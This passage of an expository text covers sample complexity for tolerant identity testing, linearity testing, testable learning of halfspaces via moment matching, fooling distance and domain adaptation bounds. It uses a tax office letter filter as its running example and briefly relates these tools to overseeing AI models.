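Canonne and colleagues found that, apart from constants and one factor of log N, tolerant identity testing takes

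√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) · max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}

samples. The first term is the cost of ordinary identity testing. With a million outcomes and ε₂ = 0.1, it comes to 100,000. Accepting distances up to ε₁ = 0.01 adds between 72,000 and a million samples, and accepting distances up to 0.05 adds 25 times as many. For 100 binary features, accepting anything up to half the rejection distance raises the requirement from about 2^50 samples to at least 2^94.

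Collision counts show why a tolerant tester needs many samples. Suppose a distribution over a million outcomes is uniform except that one outcome has an extra 1% of the probability. Its distance from uniform is only 0.01, but collisions are about 100 times as frequent as under uniformity. A second distribution, uniform on half of the outcomes, is at distance 0.5 but only doubles the collision rate. A tolerant tester must accept the first distribution and reject the second, even though the first produces far more collisions. Canonne and colleagues handle this by dividing each outcome's contribution by an estimate of how common it is, which they take from separate samples.

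A better test statistic cannot reduce the number of samples needed below the lower bound. The proof of the bound uses families of close and far distributions whose low-order moments agree. Roughly, this means that pairs, triples and somewhat larger groups of matching draws are equally common in both families. Even larger groups rarely occur when there are too few samples, so the tester cannot reliably tell the families apart.

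In practice the office does not know the reference distribution either, because it has only a sample from it, last month's letters. Testing whether two unknown distributions over N possible values are equal takes on the order of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) samples when that is more than √N/ε². For 100 binary features this means at least 2^66 samples, and a test that tolerates small differences needs more.

### Testing a function with queries

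An overseer can test at least some properties of a model much more easily if she can choose its inputs. *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) requires a tester, with high probability, to accept a function if it has the property and reject it if its distance from every function with the property is more than ε. The distance between two functions is the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from a chosen distribution.

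The classic example is the linearity test, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1993. It concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. Strings add bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0, so that 0110 + 0011 = 0101. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Every linear function reports whether the number of ones in some fixed set of positions is odd. The test repeats three steps:

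1. Choose two strings x and y uniformly at random.
2. Ask for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).

A linear function always passes. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that a function which passes one round with probability at least 1 − ε agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all strings. So a function that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of strings passes 300 rounds with probability below 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The audit of 300 letters has the same numbers, but here the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any query, only to check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

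The proof writes f as a weighted sum of the linear functions, with outputs recoded as 1 and −1. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the weight of a linear function is 1 minus twice its distance from f. The probability of passing a round is ½ + ½·(the sum of the cubed weights). That sum cannot exceed the largest weight, so if f usually passes, one weight must be close to 1 and f close to the corresponding linear function.

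This test also tolerates small errors. If f differs from a linear function on a fraction ε of strings, each of the three queries hits such a string with probability ε, so a round fails with probability at most 3ε. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states upper and lower bounds of this kind. In 1,000 rounds, the expected number of failures is at most three for a function at distance 0.1% from linear and at least ten for a function at distance 1%.

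A pass shows only that the model agrees with a linear function on most inputs, as measured under the distribution that defines the distance. For example, a model could behave linearly except when 30 particular bits are all ones. It would differ from a linear function on only about one string in a billion, and the test would almost certainly accept it. If that pattern is common in the model's inputs during use, the pass is weak evidence that the model will behave linearly there.

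For linear functions, to find the correct value at x, the overseer picks a random y and computes f(y) + f(x + y). Each query is a uniformly random string, even if f is wrong at x, so O'Donnell shows that the result is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x. This method, called self-correction, extends a guarantee about most inputs to all of them. However, it depends on an exact algebraic rule, and few tasks that people give to language models have one.

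### Testing and learning from samples alone

The overseer often cannot choose the inputs. She has only the letters that happened to arrive and an expert's verdict on each. Some learning guarantees assume that a rule from a given class fits all these verdicts, and she may want to test that assumption before relying on it.

Goldreich and colleagues show that learning gives one way to test whether a class contains a correct rule. The tester runs a learner that always outputs a rule from the class, then compares that rule with the labels of about 1/ε fresh samples. The learned rule will nearly agree with the labels if some rule in the class is correct, and will be far from correct if every rule in the class is. Testing therefore takes hardly more samples than this kind of learning.

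With queries, testing whether a function is linear can take far fewer of them than learning the function. Learning which linear function one has takes at least n queries, while the number of rounds in the linearity test does not depend on n. This advantage disappears when the tester has only random samples. Slightly fewer than n random strings are almost always linearly independent, so any labels on them fit some linear function, and the tester would have no grounds to reject even labels chosen by coin tosses.

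Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020) prove in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* that many other classes behave in nearly the same way when the input distribution is unknown. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, and it determines how many samples learning takes. For halfspaces, which output yes when a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, the VC dimension is roughly the number of features n. Testing whether a halfspace fits the labels takes at least on the order of n/log n samples, so it saves at most a logarithmic factor over learning one. If the inputs are known to be Gaussian, about √n samples are enough for testing.

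The proof uses random labels again. If the inputs come from only about n suitably placed points, some halfspace fits every labelling of them. If they come from several times as many points, a random labelling is almost certainly far from every halfspace. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to judge how many different inputs exist, which is known to take nearly as many samples as there are inputs. But Blais and colleagues find tests that need substantially fewer samples for rules that depend on only a few features and for monotone rules, where switching a feature on never changes a yes to a no.

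Sometimes the overseer can ask the easier question of how well the best rule in a class would do. This number, opt, was missing in Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's example of a rule that errs on 25% of cases. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, estimate the corresponding quantity for linear prediction of a numerical label. If the d features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, about √d labelled samples are enough to estimate how much of the label's variance the best linear rule could explain, while finding that rule takes about d samples.

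Using pairs again reduces the number of samples needed. For two samples with features x and x′ and labels y and y′, the product y·y′·(x·x′) on average equals the variance that the best linear rule explains. With d features, a single product varies by about √d, but m samples supply about m²/2 products, so the error falls to roughly √d/m when m is smaller than d. With 10,000 features, 1,000 labeled samples give an error of about 0.1, constants aside, although they are far too few to learn the rule.

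This shortcut needs its own assumptions. Kong and Valiant prove that without limits on the correlations between features or the size of the coefficients, distinguishing a perfect linear relationship from pure noise takes on the order of d samples. If extreme values are rare enough, unlabelled data can help, because the overseer can estimate the correlations from letters that no expert has read. For yes-or-no labels, their result requires Gaussian inputs and a particular model of how labels arise, and it does not cover classes of unequal size. This excludes most audits, because wrong answers are hopefully much rarer than right ones.

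### Stronger access and structured distributions

There are two usual ways to avoid needing the 2^50 samples that a hundred binary features require. Bun and colleagues add a third, which is to replace total variation with a weaker measure called fooling distance.

One approach is to give the tester more than plain samples. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017) lets the tester restrict the values of any features and draw a sample that meets those restrictions, such as a letter that mentions a pension and comes from a company. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (2019) shows that testing uniformity over n binary features this way takes about √n/ε² draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, this is around 1,000 draws, compared with 10^17 ordinary samples.

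The method fixes some features at random and checks whether the others are still balanced. Suppose the hundredth feature is "yes" exactly when an odd number of the other 99 are. Each feature may be balanced on its own, but fixing the other 99 determines the hundredth. *Uniformity Testing over Hypergrids with Subcube Conditioning* (2023) extends the method to features with more than two values.

Such access is realistic when a program generates the inputs, but less so for letters from the public. The archive will rarely contain even one letter that matches 50 chosen features, and the office cannot obtain more on demand.

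The other way is to assume the distribution has a simple structure. If the 100 features are independent, their 100 frequencies determine the whole distribution, and the tester only has to check whether each is close to one half. This again takes on the order of √n/ε² samples but requires no special access.

But independence is itself an assumption, and an overseer who relies on it to avoid collecting 2^50 samples would need about 2^50 samples to test it. Goldreich and colleagues consider strings made of n independent tosses of one coin with unknown bias. Estimating the bias is enough to learn such a distribution, but testing whether a distribution has this form takes exponentially many samples. This is because a fair coin makes all strings equally likely, and a tester cannot distinguish that from a uniform choice among a random half of the strings until some strings repeat in the sample.

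## Testing only what the learner needs

Tests for independence or for a Gaussian distribution must detect every possible departure, but most departures don't matter to an overseer who only wants a learned rule to work. When the tax office trains a filter that forwards difficult letters to a specialist, it needs to know that the filter is nearly as good as the best one of its kind, but it doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the letters. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's approach, now called testable learning, tests only what the learner relies on.

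### Why learners assume Gaussian inputs

Suppose the office measures n numerical features of each letter, such as its length and the largest sum of money it mentions. The office wants its filter to be a halfspace, meaning a rule that sends a letter to the specialist when a weighted sum of the letter's features exceeds a threshold. An overseer of an AI system might use the same kind of rule to monitor the system with little compute, flagging an output when a weighted sum of the network's internal values is too high.

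If some halfspace agrees with all of the expert's verdicts, finding one is easy. But real verdicts contain mistakes and exceptions, so the office needs an agnostic learner, which must also work out which verdicts to ignore. When Rubinfeld and Vasilyan wrote, decades of research had produced no agnostic algorithm for halfspaces that avoids running times exponential in n on arbitrary inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, a known algorithm takes time n^Õ(1/ε²), which is polynomial in n for a fixed tolerance ε. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out.

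Some classes, such as arbitrary convex sets, can be learned from a finite number of samples when the inputs are Gaussian, but not when they can follow any distribution. Most agnostic learners for data with many features therefore assume Gaussian inputs, or uniform inputs if the features are binary. If the inputs follow another distribution, these learners may return a poor rule without warning.

### The definition

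Bun and colleagues combine Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's separate tester and learner into one algorithm, which either rejects its labelled samples or outputs a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule the algorithm outputs must have error at most opt + ε (soundness), and the algorithm must not reject samples whose inputs follow the reference distribution (completeness).

Soundness applies to every possible source, but completeness only to those with the right marginal, whatever their labels. The algorithm must therefore accept Gaussian letters even if the expert gave her verdicts by tossing a coin. A tester-learner has to both test and learn, so a tester that takes far longer than the learner would cancel the benefit of the assumption.

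### The halfspace algorithm

In Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main example, the algorithm learns halfspaces, and the reference distribution is a standard Gaussian, with independent features that each have mean 0 and variance 1. If the office expects a Gaussian with a different known mean and covariance, it can rescale the features first.

The test uses moments, which are averages of products of features. The degree of a moment is the number of factors in the product, counting repeats. For a standard Gaussian, the average of x₁² is 1, the average of x₁⁴ is 3 and the average of x₁²x₂² is 1. If any feature appears an odd number of times, as in x₁x₂ or x₁³, the average is 0.

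The algorithm has four steps:

1. Truncate. For each feature, estimate how often its absolute value exceeds a cut-off t. Reject if the estimate reaches ε/(10n) for any feature. Otherwise discard the few letters with a feature beyond the cut-off.
2. Estimate moments. On fresh letters, compute every moment up to a degree Δ, which is about 1/ε⁴ times a logarithmic factor.
3. Compare. Reject if any of these averages differs from the Gaussian value by more than 1/(2n^Δ).
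4. Fit a polynomial. Code the labels as 1 and −1, and find the polynomial of somewhat lower degree that is closest to them in average absolute difference. Forward a letter if the polynomial's value exceeds a suitable threshold.

The truncation is needed because a few very large values can dominate an average, and some distributions have infinite moments. The first three steps do not use the labels.

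The last step works whenever some low-degree polynomial is close to the best halfspace. This halfspace errs on a fraction opt of letters. Its output differs from the label by 2 on each of them, so the average difference is 2·opt. If a polynomial stays within ε of the halfspace on average, its average difference from the labels is at most 2·opt + ε, and the fitted polynomial does at least as well. Now pick the threshold at random between −1 and 1. If the polynomial's value is a distance a from the correct label, the threshold gives the wrong answer with probability at most a/2. A random threshold therefore errs on at most opt + ε/2 of letters on average, and the best threshold does no worse. (Sampling error adds a little to this.)

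So the learner only needs inputs on which low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well. A halfspace jumps from −1 to 1 at its threshold, while a polynomial changes gradually there and grows without limit far away. The approximation is therefore poor for letters whose weighted sum is very close to the threshold or very large. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if the moments match, both kinds of letter are rare, whatever the weights. Once the weights are scaled to length 1, the fraction of letters whose sum falls in an interval of width ε is at most a constant times ε, and large sums are about as rare as under a Gaussian.

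The algorithm takes n^Õ(1/ε⁴) samples and a similar amount of time, which is far from practical. For ε = 0.1, the formula for Δ requires moments up to degree 281,000. The result concerns how the number of samples and the running time grow with the number of features when ε stays fixed.

### Why moments are enough

Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, gave a more general explanation, which also lowers the degree. It uses sandwiching polynomials, which for a rule f are two low-degree polynomials, one never below f and one never above it. Each must be within ε of f on average under the reference distribution.

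Suppose f outputs 1 when a single feature x is at least 3 in absolute value, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial x²/9 is never below f, because it is at least 1 whenever f is 1 and is never negative. If the average of x² is 1, then x²/9 averages 1/9, so f flags at most 11% of letters. If the average of x⁴ is also 3, as it is for a Gaussian, x⁴/81 lowers the limit to 3/81, or 3.7%. If the average of x⁶ is 15, again as for a Gaussian, x⁶/729 lowers it to 15/729, or 2.1%. Under an actual Gaussian, f flags 0.27% of letters. The constant 0 can serve as the lower polynomial, since f is never negative. The office can therefore use a few averages to show that the share of flagged letters is between 0 and 2.1%, even if it knows nothing else about the distribution.

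This works because a polynomial's average depends only on the distribution's moments. If a distribution has the same relevant moments as the reference, both sandwiching polynomials have the same averages under the two distributions, and the average of f lies between those two values.

Sandwiching also explains why the learner succeeds. At every point, f lies between the lower and upper polynomials, so the upper polynomial differs from f by at most the gap between the two. Because this gap is itself a polynomial, its average is the same under any distribution that shares the reference distribution's low-degree moments, where it is at most 2ε. The upper polynomial is therefore a good approximation to f on the office's actual letters, and the fitting step works. An ordinary approximation p doesn't guarantee this, because the error |p − f| is not a polynomial. It may be small on average for Gaussian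 inputs but large for other inputs with the same low-degree moments.

In practice the office can only check that the moments match approximately. If each moment may be off by up to δ, a polynomial's average may be off by up to δ times the sum of its coefficients' absolute values, so the coefficients must not be too large. Gollakota and colleagues prove that suitable polynomials exist exactly when every distribution that passes the moment check gives f nearly the same average. The proof uses linear programming. One program maximizes the average of f over distributions whose moments are within δ of the reference. Its dual minimizes the average of a polynomial above f plus a penalty for large coefficients. The two programs have the same optimal value.

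For halfspaces, moments of degree Õ(1/ε²) are enough, which lowers the running time to n^Õ(1/ε²). This matches the best learner that assumes Gaussian inputs without testing them, so at this level of precision the test adds no running time. The same bound holds for any fixed function of a constant number of halfspaces. The method also works for constant-depth circuits on yes-or-no features. It does not work for every class that has a good learner, because testing increases the running time exponentially for convex sets and monotone functions.

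If the features are yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and −1 and the reference is uniform, every product of distinct features should average 0. For halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the test needs products of up to about 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. An office that records only 100 features would have to check all 2^100 products, which is worse than the 2^50 samples needed to test uniformity directly. The method saves work only when there are many more features or the rules are simpler. For example, a rule that depends on at most three features is a polynomial of degree at most three, so it can serve as both of its own sandwiching polynomials. With 100 features, the office would then have to check only 166,750 averages.

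### What acceptance certifies

If a tester-learner accepts, this guarantees only that the learned rule's error is at most opt + ε on the source that supplied the letters, except with the small probability δ that the procedure fails.

The tester does not certify that the inputs are Gaussian. It accepts the earlier source that picks at random from a huge stored list of Gaussian values, because that source has almost exactly the right moments. The same happens with 100 yes-or-no features if the hundredth is "yes" exactly when an odd number of the others are. This distribution is at distance 1/2 from uniform, but every product of up to 99 features averages 0. A tester for rules that use three features correctly accepts it, because no such rule can distinguish it from the uniform distribution.

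Acceptance does not certify that opt is small either. If the expert tossed a coin for each verdict, the moment test would still accept. The learned filter would then err on about half of all letters, and the guarantee would still hold because every halfspace would do about as badly.

Acceptance does make an error rate measured on fresh letters more informative. In the earlier example, the rule errs on 25% of fresh cases and ε = 0.01. Acceptance means that this 25% is at most opt + 1%, so every halfspace errs on at least 24% of letters, apart from measurement error. Collecting more letters would therefore hardly help, and the office should consider a richer class of rules.

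If the tester rejects, that is evidence that the inputs don't follow the reference distribution. The learned rule may still be good, or a much better halfspace may exist. Either way, the rule's measured error on fresh letters is valid.

### Faster tests and broader families

Because ε appears in the exponent of n^Õ(1/ε²), the running time rises very quickly as the tolerance shrinks. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε, but it guarantees only that the error is at most a constant times opt, plus ε. If the constant were 3 and the best halfspace erred on 8% of letters, the filter could err on 24% plus ε. The algorithm still achieves opt + ε under Massart noise, where the labels come from a halfspace and each is wrong with a probability below some limit under one half. Both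 results require the halfspace's threshold to be zero.

The algorithm first uses the labels to find a candidate halfspace by gradient descent. Whether this candidate is close to the best halfspace depends on how the letters near its boundary are distributed. These letters may be a small share of the total, and a fast moment test on the whole sample would be too coarse to reveal much about them. The tester therefore checks the moments of the letters in a thin band around the boundary. Further tests confirm that two halfspaces whose boundaries meet at a small angle disagree on few letters.

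These tests all compare the data with one reference distribution. They may reject a harmless source because its moments differ from the reference's, so an office with real letters could expect many rejections. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) introduced universal tester-learners, which must accept every distribution in a family. The paper's tester-learner accepts, among others, all strongly log-concave distributions, whose density is a Gaussian density multiplied by a function with a concave logarithm. It runs in polynomial time and has the same two kinds of error bound. The proof that it also accepts all log-concave distributions relies on the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture about convex bodies, except under Massart noise.

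The universal tester checks a property that the learner uses directly, rather than comparing moments with a reference. The letters near the candidate's boundary must be spread out in every direction along it. A small amount of spread is enough, and it follows if the ratio of the fourth moment to the square of the second moment is not too large in any direction. For a Gaussian this ratio is 3, and by the Paley–Zygmund inequality at least one letter in twelve then has a squared value in that direction above half the average. The tester cannot check infinitely many directions one by one, so it looks for an algebraic proof, written as a sum of squares, that the ratio is bounded in all of them.

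For practical use this change probably matters more than the faster running time, because a test that rejects nearly all real data certifies nothing.

### Fooling distance

The moment tests do not require the inputs to be close to the reference in total variation. They only require that rules in the relevant class cannot tell the difference. Bun and colleagues turn this into a measure of distance. Let F be a class of functions that output 0 or 1. The fooling distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference, over all f in F, between the probability that f outputs 1 under P and the probability that it does so under Q:

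dist(P, Q) = max over f in F of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)|.

If F contains every possible function, this is the total variation distance. A smaller class gives a smaller or equal distance. Bun and colleagues give the example of medical records from patients with a certain disease. A researcher wants to know whether a simple decision tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions in turn, picks out a group that is over-represented among the patients. She may not care whether the records differ from the general population in some more intricate way.

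An identity tester against F must accept if P equals the reference distribution and reject if the fooling distance between them is more than ε. The simplest tester computes how often each f in F outputs 1 on the sample and rejects if any of these frequencies differs by more than ε/2 from its value under the reference distribution.

Hoeffding's bound shows how few letters this can require. Suppose the office records 100 yes-or-no features and wants to detect a change of more than ten percentage points in the share of letters in any group defined by the answers to three features. There are 161,700 ways to choose the features and eight combinations of answers, so there are 1,293,600 groups. If the office knows the exact distribution of last month's letters, 3,553 new letters are enough to estimate every group's share within five points at once, with 95% confidence. If it has only a sample of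 last month's letters, about 15,000 letters from each month are enough. The corresponding tests in total variation distance require at least 2^50 letters in the first case and 2^66 in the second.

When F is infinite, its VC dimension v replaces the logarithm of the number of functions, and on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² samples are enough for any reference distribution. For halfspaces on 100 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. Bun and colleagues note that a polynomial number of samples is enough even if F contains all circuits of some fixed polynomial size. But this bound doesn't limit computation time, and comparing the frequencies of all such functions could take far too long.

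Rademacher complexity depends on the actual distribution of inputs, whereas the VC dimension depends on the worst possible set of inputs. To compute it, we draw m inputs, label each by tossing a coin, and find the rule in F that matches or contradicts these labels most often. If the best rule agrees with 600 labels out of 1,000 and disagrees with 400, it scores (600 − 400)/1,000 = 0.2. The Rademacher complexity R_m is the average of this score over many repetitions. It is 1 if the class can fit any labels on typical samples, and close to 0 if it can hardly fit random labels.

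If R_m is at most ε/16 under the reference distribution, m samples plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more are enough for an identity test. The overseer can test whether her own data meet this condition by tossing the coins herself and estimating R_m. If the estimate is too high, she rejects, because the inputs do not follow the reference distribution. If it is low, the frequencies in her sample are reliable for every f in F.

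Conversely, if R_m is above 4ε and m is not too small, every tester needs at least on the order of √m samples. To see why, draw m letters from the reference distribution and toss a coin for each to divide them into two piles. Since the class can fit random labels fairly well, some rule outputs 1 noticeably more often on one pile than on the other, so at least one pile is far from the reference in fooling distance. But a tester who draws far fewer than √m letters from that pile will probably see no repeats, and so cannot distinguish them from fresh draws from the reference.

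The upper bound can be as large as the square of the lower bound. In a 2022 paper, Gollakota and colleagues found nearly the same two bounds for testable learning, but the two tasks can require different numbers of samples. For rules that output 1 on a union of k intervals, identity testing takes on the order of √k samples, while learning takes on the order of k.

Fooling distance can also replace total variation distance when both distributions have a simple structure. Total variation distance is the difference between the probabilities under P and Q of one event, the set of outcomes more likely under P than under Q. If F contains this event for every pair of distributions under consideration, the two distances are equal. Bun and colleagues use this equality to test distributions that are uniform within each leaf of a small decision tree. The overseer must still assume that the distributions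 have this structure.

### Turning a learner into a tester

Bun and colleagues prove that identity testing against F is never much harder than testable learning of F. They do this by turning a question about distributions into one about classification.

The office mixes letters from two sources. For each letter it tosses a coin. On heads it takes one of this month's letters, from distribution P, and labels it 1. On tails it takes a letter from the reference distribution Q and labels it 0. A rule f tries to guess the source, and its error is

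½·P(f = 0) + ½·Q(f = 1) = ½ − ½·(P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)).

The best rule makes the difference in brackets as large as possible. If F is closed under negation, meaning that it contains the opposite of each of its rules, the largest value of this difference is the fooling distance. Therefore

opt = ½ − ½·dist(P, Q).

Suppose 30% of the reference letters mention a pension but only 20% of this month's do, and no other rule in F separates the months better. The fooling distance is 0.1, so the best error is 0.45. The rule with this error labels a letter "this month" when it does not mention a pension. It is wrong on 20% of this month's letters and 70% of the reference letters, which averages 45%. Without negations, F might contain only the opposite rule, whose error is 55%. The value of opt is 0.5 when the distributions are identical and 0 when some rule in F separates them perfectly.

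To test whether the fooling distance exceeds ε, the office runs a tester-learner with tolerance ε/5 on the mixed letters. If P equals Q, the mixture has the reference marginal and the tester-learner must accept with high probability, so a rejection is evidence that the letters have changed. If the tester-learner accepts, the office measures the learned rule's error on fresh mixed letters and rejects if this error is clearly below one half.

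For ε = 0.1, a fooling distance above 0.1 makes opt less than 0.45, so the learned rule errs on less than 47% of the letters. If nothing has changed, every rule errs on exactly 50%, because the labels are coin tosses independent of the letters. Bun and colleagues set the cut-off at 48.25%. About 12,000 fresh letters measure the error to within 1.25 percentage points at 95% confidence, enough to separate the two cases.

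Measuring the error is enough here because the office knows opt for the case it wants to accept. The reduction also makes testing faster, because the tester-learner for halfspaces finds a nearly optimal halfspace in time n^Õ(1/ε²), while the VC bound gives no efficient way to compare infinitely many of them.

### Keeping to the chosen class

The halfspace algorithm outputs a polynomial with a threshold, not a halfspace. For 100 features and degree four, the polynomial has 4.6 million coefficients. An office that wants staff to understand its filter may insist on a halfspace or a small decision tree. A learner is proper if its output always belongs to the class it competes with.

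Bun and colleagues obtain testable proper learners by allowing queries, in which the learner chooses a letter and asks for its label. The office first tests its real letters against the reference distribution. It then generates letters from the reference, asks for their labels and runs a proper learner that works under that distribution. Finally, it checks that the learned rule has about the same error on real letters as on generated ones.

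The guarantee requires that each rule's error on real letters be within ε of its error on generated letters. The learned rule's error on real letters is then at most ε above its error on generated letters. Its error on generated letters is at most ε above the lowest possible there, which is at most ε above opt, the lowest possible error on real letters. The learned rule's error on real letters is therefore at most opt + 3ε.

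An ordinary identity test against F does not establish this directly, because it compares how often each rule outputs 1, while the guarantee depends on how often each rule disagrees with the labels. Bun and colleagues address this by sorting the letters by label and building two mixtures. One combines real difficult letters with generated easy ones, and the other combines generated difficult letters with real easy ones. Both have the same share of difficult letters as the reference. If some rule's error differs substantially between real and generated letters, then either the share of difficult letters has changed or at least one mixture is far from the reference in fooling distance. The ordinary test can detect both, although the tolerance becomes seven times as large. The office can get the ordinary test from an existing improper tester-learner, using the mixing construction above.

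For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the resulting proper learner needs n^Õ(1/ε²) samples and queries, about as many samples as the improper one. A similar result holds for decision trees with s leaves and uniform inputs, where the running time is (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)).

Without querying the expert, Bun and colleagues can still learn a proper rule, but they guarantee only that its error is at most 3·opt + ε. The office first learns an improper rule from its labelled letters, then queries that rule instead of the expert. Suppose the best small decision tree errs on 8% of letters. The improper rule also errs on about 8%, so it disagrees with the best tree on at most about 16%. The proper learner finds a tree about as close to the improper rule as the best tree is. This tree may therefore disagree with the expert on up to about 24% of letters (16% + 8%).

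Whether queries are practical depends on where the labels come from. A program can label as many generated letters as the office likes. But a human expert would have to judge random combinations of features, most of which match no letter a taxpayer would write.

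## Testing whether a learned rule carries over to new inputs

A tester-learner needs labelled letters from the same source as the letters the filter will be used on. But the tax office trains its filter on last year's letters, which the expert has labelled, and then uses it on this year's unlabelled letters.

Suppose the office again considers only filters that react to a single keyword. Last year, every letter mentioned either both a pension and a foreign country or neither, and the expert marked as difficult exactly the letters that mentioned both. The "pension" and "abroad" filters therefore both match all her verdicts. This year the state pension changes, and 20% of letters mention a pension but no foreign country. Of the two, only the "pension" filter forwards them.

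Unlabelled letters show how often the two filters disagree, but not which one is right. Any decision on a disputed letter is wrong either if the first filter is right or if the second is. So whatever method the office uses, its error rate is at least 10% in one of those two cases.

### Separating inputs from labels

Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound on the new error of any rule h from a class F:

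err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + disc + λ.

The discrepancy, disc, measures how far the inputs have shifted. For each pair of rules in F, compare how often they disagree on new inputs with how often they disagreed on old ones. The discrepancy is the largest difference for any pair, which makes it the fooling distance for functions that output 1 wherever two rules in F disagree. The joint error λ is the lowest total error that a single rule can achieve on old and new inputs:

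λ = min over f in F of (err_old(f) + err_new(f)).

To prove the bound, let f* be the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a new letter, then either f* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so err_new(h) is at most err_new(f*) plus the rate at which they disagree on new letters. This disagreement rate is at most disc higher than the rate on old letters. On old letters, the rules disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most err_old(h) + err_old(f*). Adding these up gives the bound.

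If F contains only the two keywords, the discrepancy is 0.2. If "abroad" is right in both years, λ is 0, and the bound for the "pension" filter is 20%, which equals the filter's error.

Mandap and colleagues' inequality for distribution shift needs a single distance that covers letters together with their correct answers. In this bound, by contrast, the discrepancy depends only on the letters, so the office can estimate it without the expert. But for halfspaces on 100 features, the formula requires several million letters from each year before the sampling error falls to 0.1.

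The office cannot estimate λ this way. Suppose a new treaty makes letters about foreign pensions simple, and they are a tenth of this year's mail. Both filters now misclassify that tenth, so λ is at least 0.1, but the office cannot detect this by counting keywords. It can use old labels to show that λ is large but not that it is small, because λ is never below the lowest error achievable on last year's letters.

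### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed without labelled examples from deployment unless the discrepancy and λ are both small. A popular third assumption, covariate shift, holds if the correct label for any given input stays the same and only the frequencies of inputs change. Assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either a small discrepancy or a small λ.

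The two keywords illustrate the second combination. Each letter has one correct verdict, and λ is 0, but the office cannot choose between the filters.

For the first combination, the paper uses points on a line, which can be read as sums of money. Suppose last year's letters concerned odd sums from 1 to 999 euros, all equally common, and all the letters were simple. This year's letters concern even sums from 2 to 1,000 euros, again all equally common, and all are difficult. Each of the office's filters forwards letters about sums above a certain limit. Covariate shift holds because no sum occurs in both years. The share of letters in any range of sums differs by at most 0.2 percentage points between the years, and in each year some limit matches every verdict. But any limit that matches all of last year's verdicts is wrong on at least 99.8% of this year's letters.

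The example is contrived, but it shows a real weakness of the covariate shift assumption. The assumption only constrains inputs that occur in both years, and hardly any two letters are identical, so any correct verdicts on this year's letters will be consistent with it.

A common remedy is to give more weight to old letters that resemble the new ones. *Impossibility Theorems* constructs pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, but this reweighting greatly improves the learned rule in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

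*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the problem remains hard even under stronger assumptions. Suppose covariate shift holds, every possible letter was at least half as common last year as it is this year, and the office knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for this year. In the worst case, the office needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N) letters from the two years together, where N is the number of possible letters. With 100 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 870 trillion letters, most of which can be unlabelled.

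The office is better off if it has a rule that works well on last year's letters. If covariate shift holds and every letter was at least half as common last year as it is this year, the error can at most double, so an error of 1% last year means at most 2% this year. But someone would have to establish how much more common each kind of letter has become, and Ben-David (2012) warns in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that this may take unrealistically large samples.

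### Testable learning with distribution shift

One test based on the 2010 bound is to estimate the discrepancy and refuse to use the filter if the discrepancy is too large. But the known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid computing it. Their learner receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either rejects or outputs a rule. It must accept, with high probability, if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution. If it accepts and some rule in the class is right on both sets of inputs (λ = 0), the output rule's error on deployment inputs must be at most ε. If it accepts but no rule in the class is right on both, the bound is a constant times λ, plus ε. The definition places no restrictions on the deployment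 inputs, but the algorithms need training inputs from a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian.

No learner can remove λ from this bound. Suppose the input distribution stays the same but a court ruling reverses every verdict. The learner must therefore accept, and because it has the same data as it would without the ruling, it must output the same rule, which is now wrong almost everywhere. Here λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, but the learner would also fail to detect a ruling that reversed a tenth of the verdicts.

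Their simplest algorithm learns halfspaces with a threshold of zero when λ = 0. The labelled letters determine the weights up to a small error, and every halfspace within that error is still a candidate. All candidates agree on most letters. The letters on which they differ form the disagreement region, and the learner rejects if too many new letters fall into it. In the keyword example, the region is the letters that mention only one of the two keywords. These make up 20% of the new letters, so the learner would reject for any small ε.

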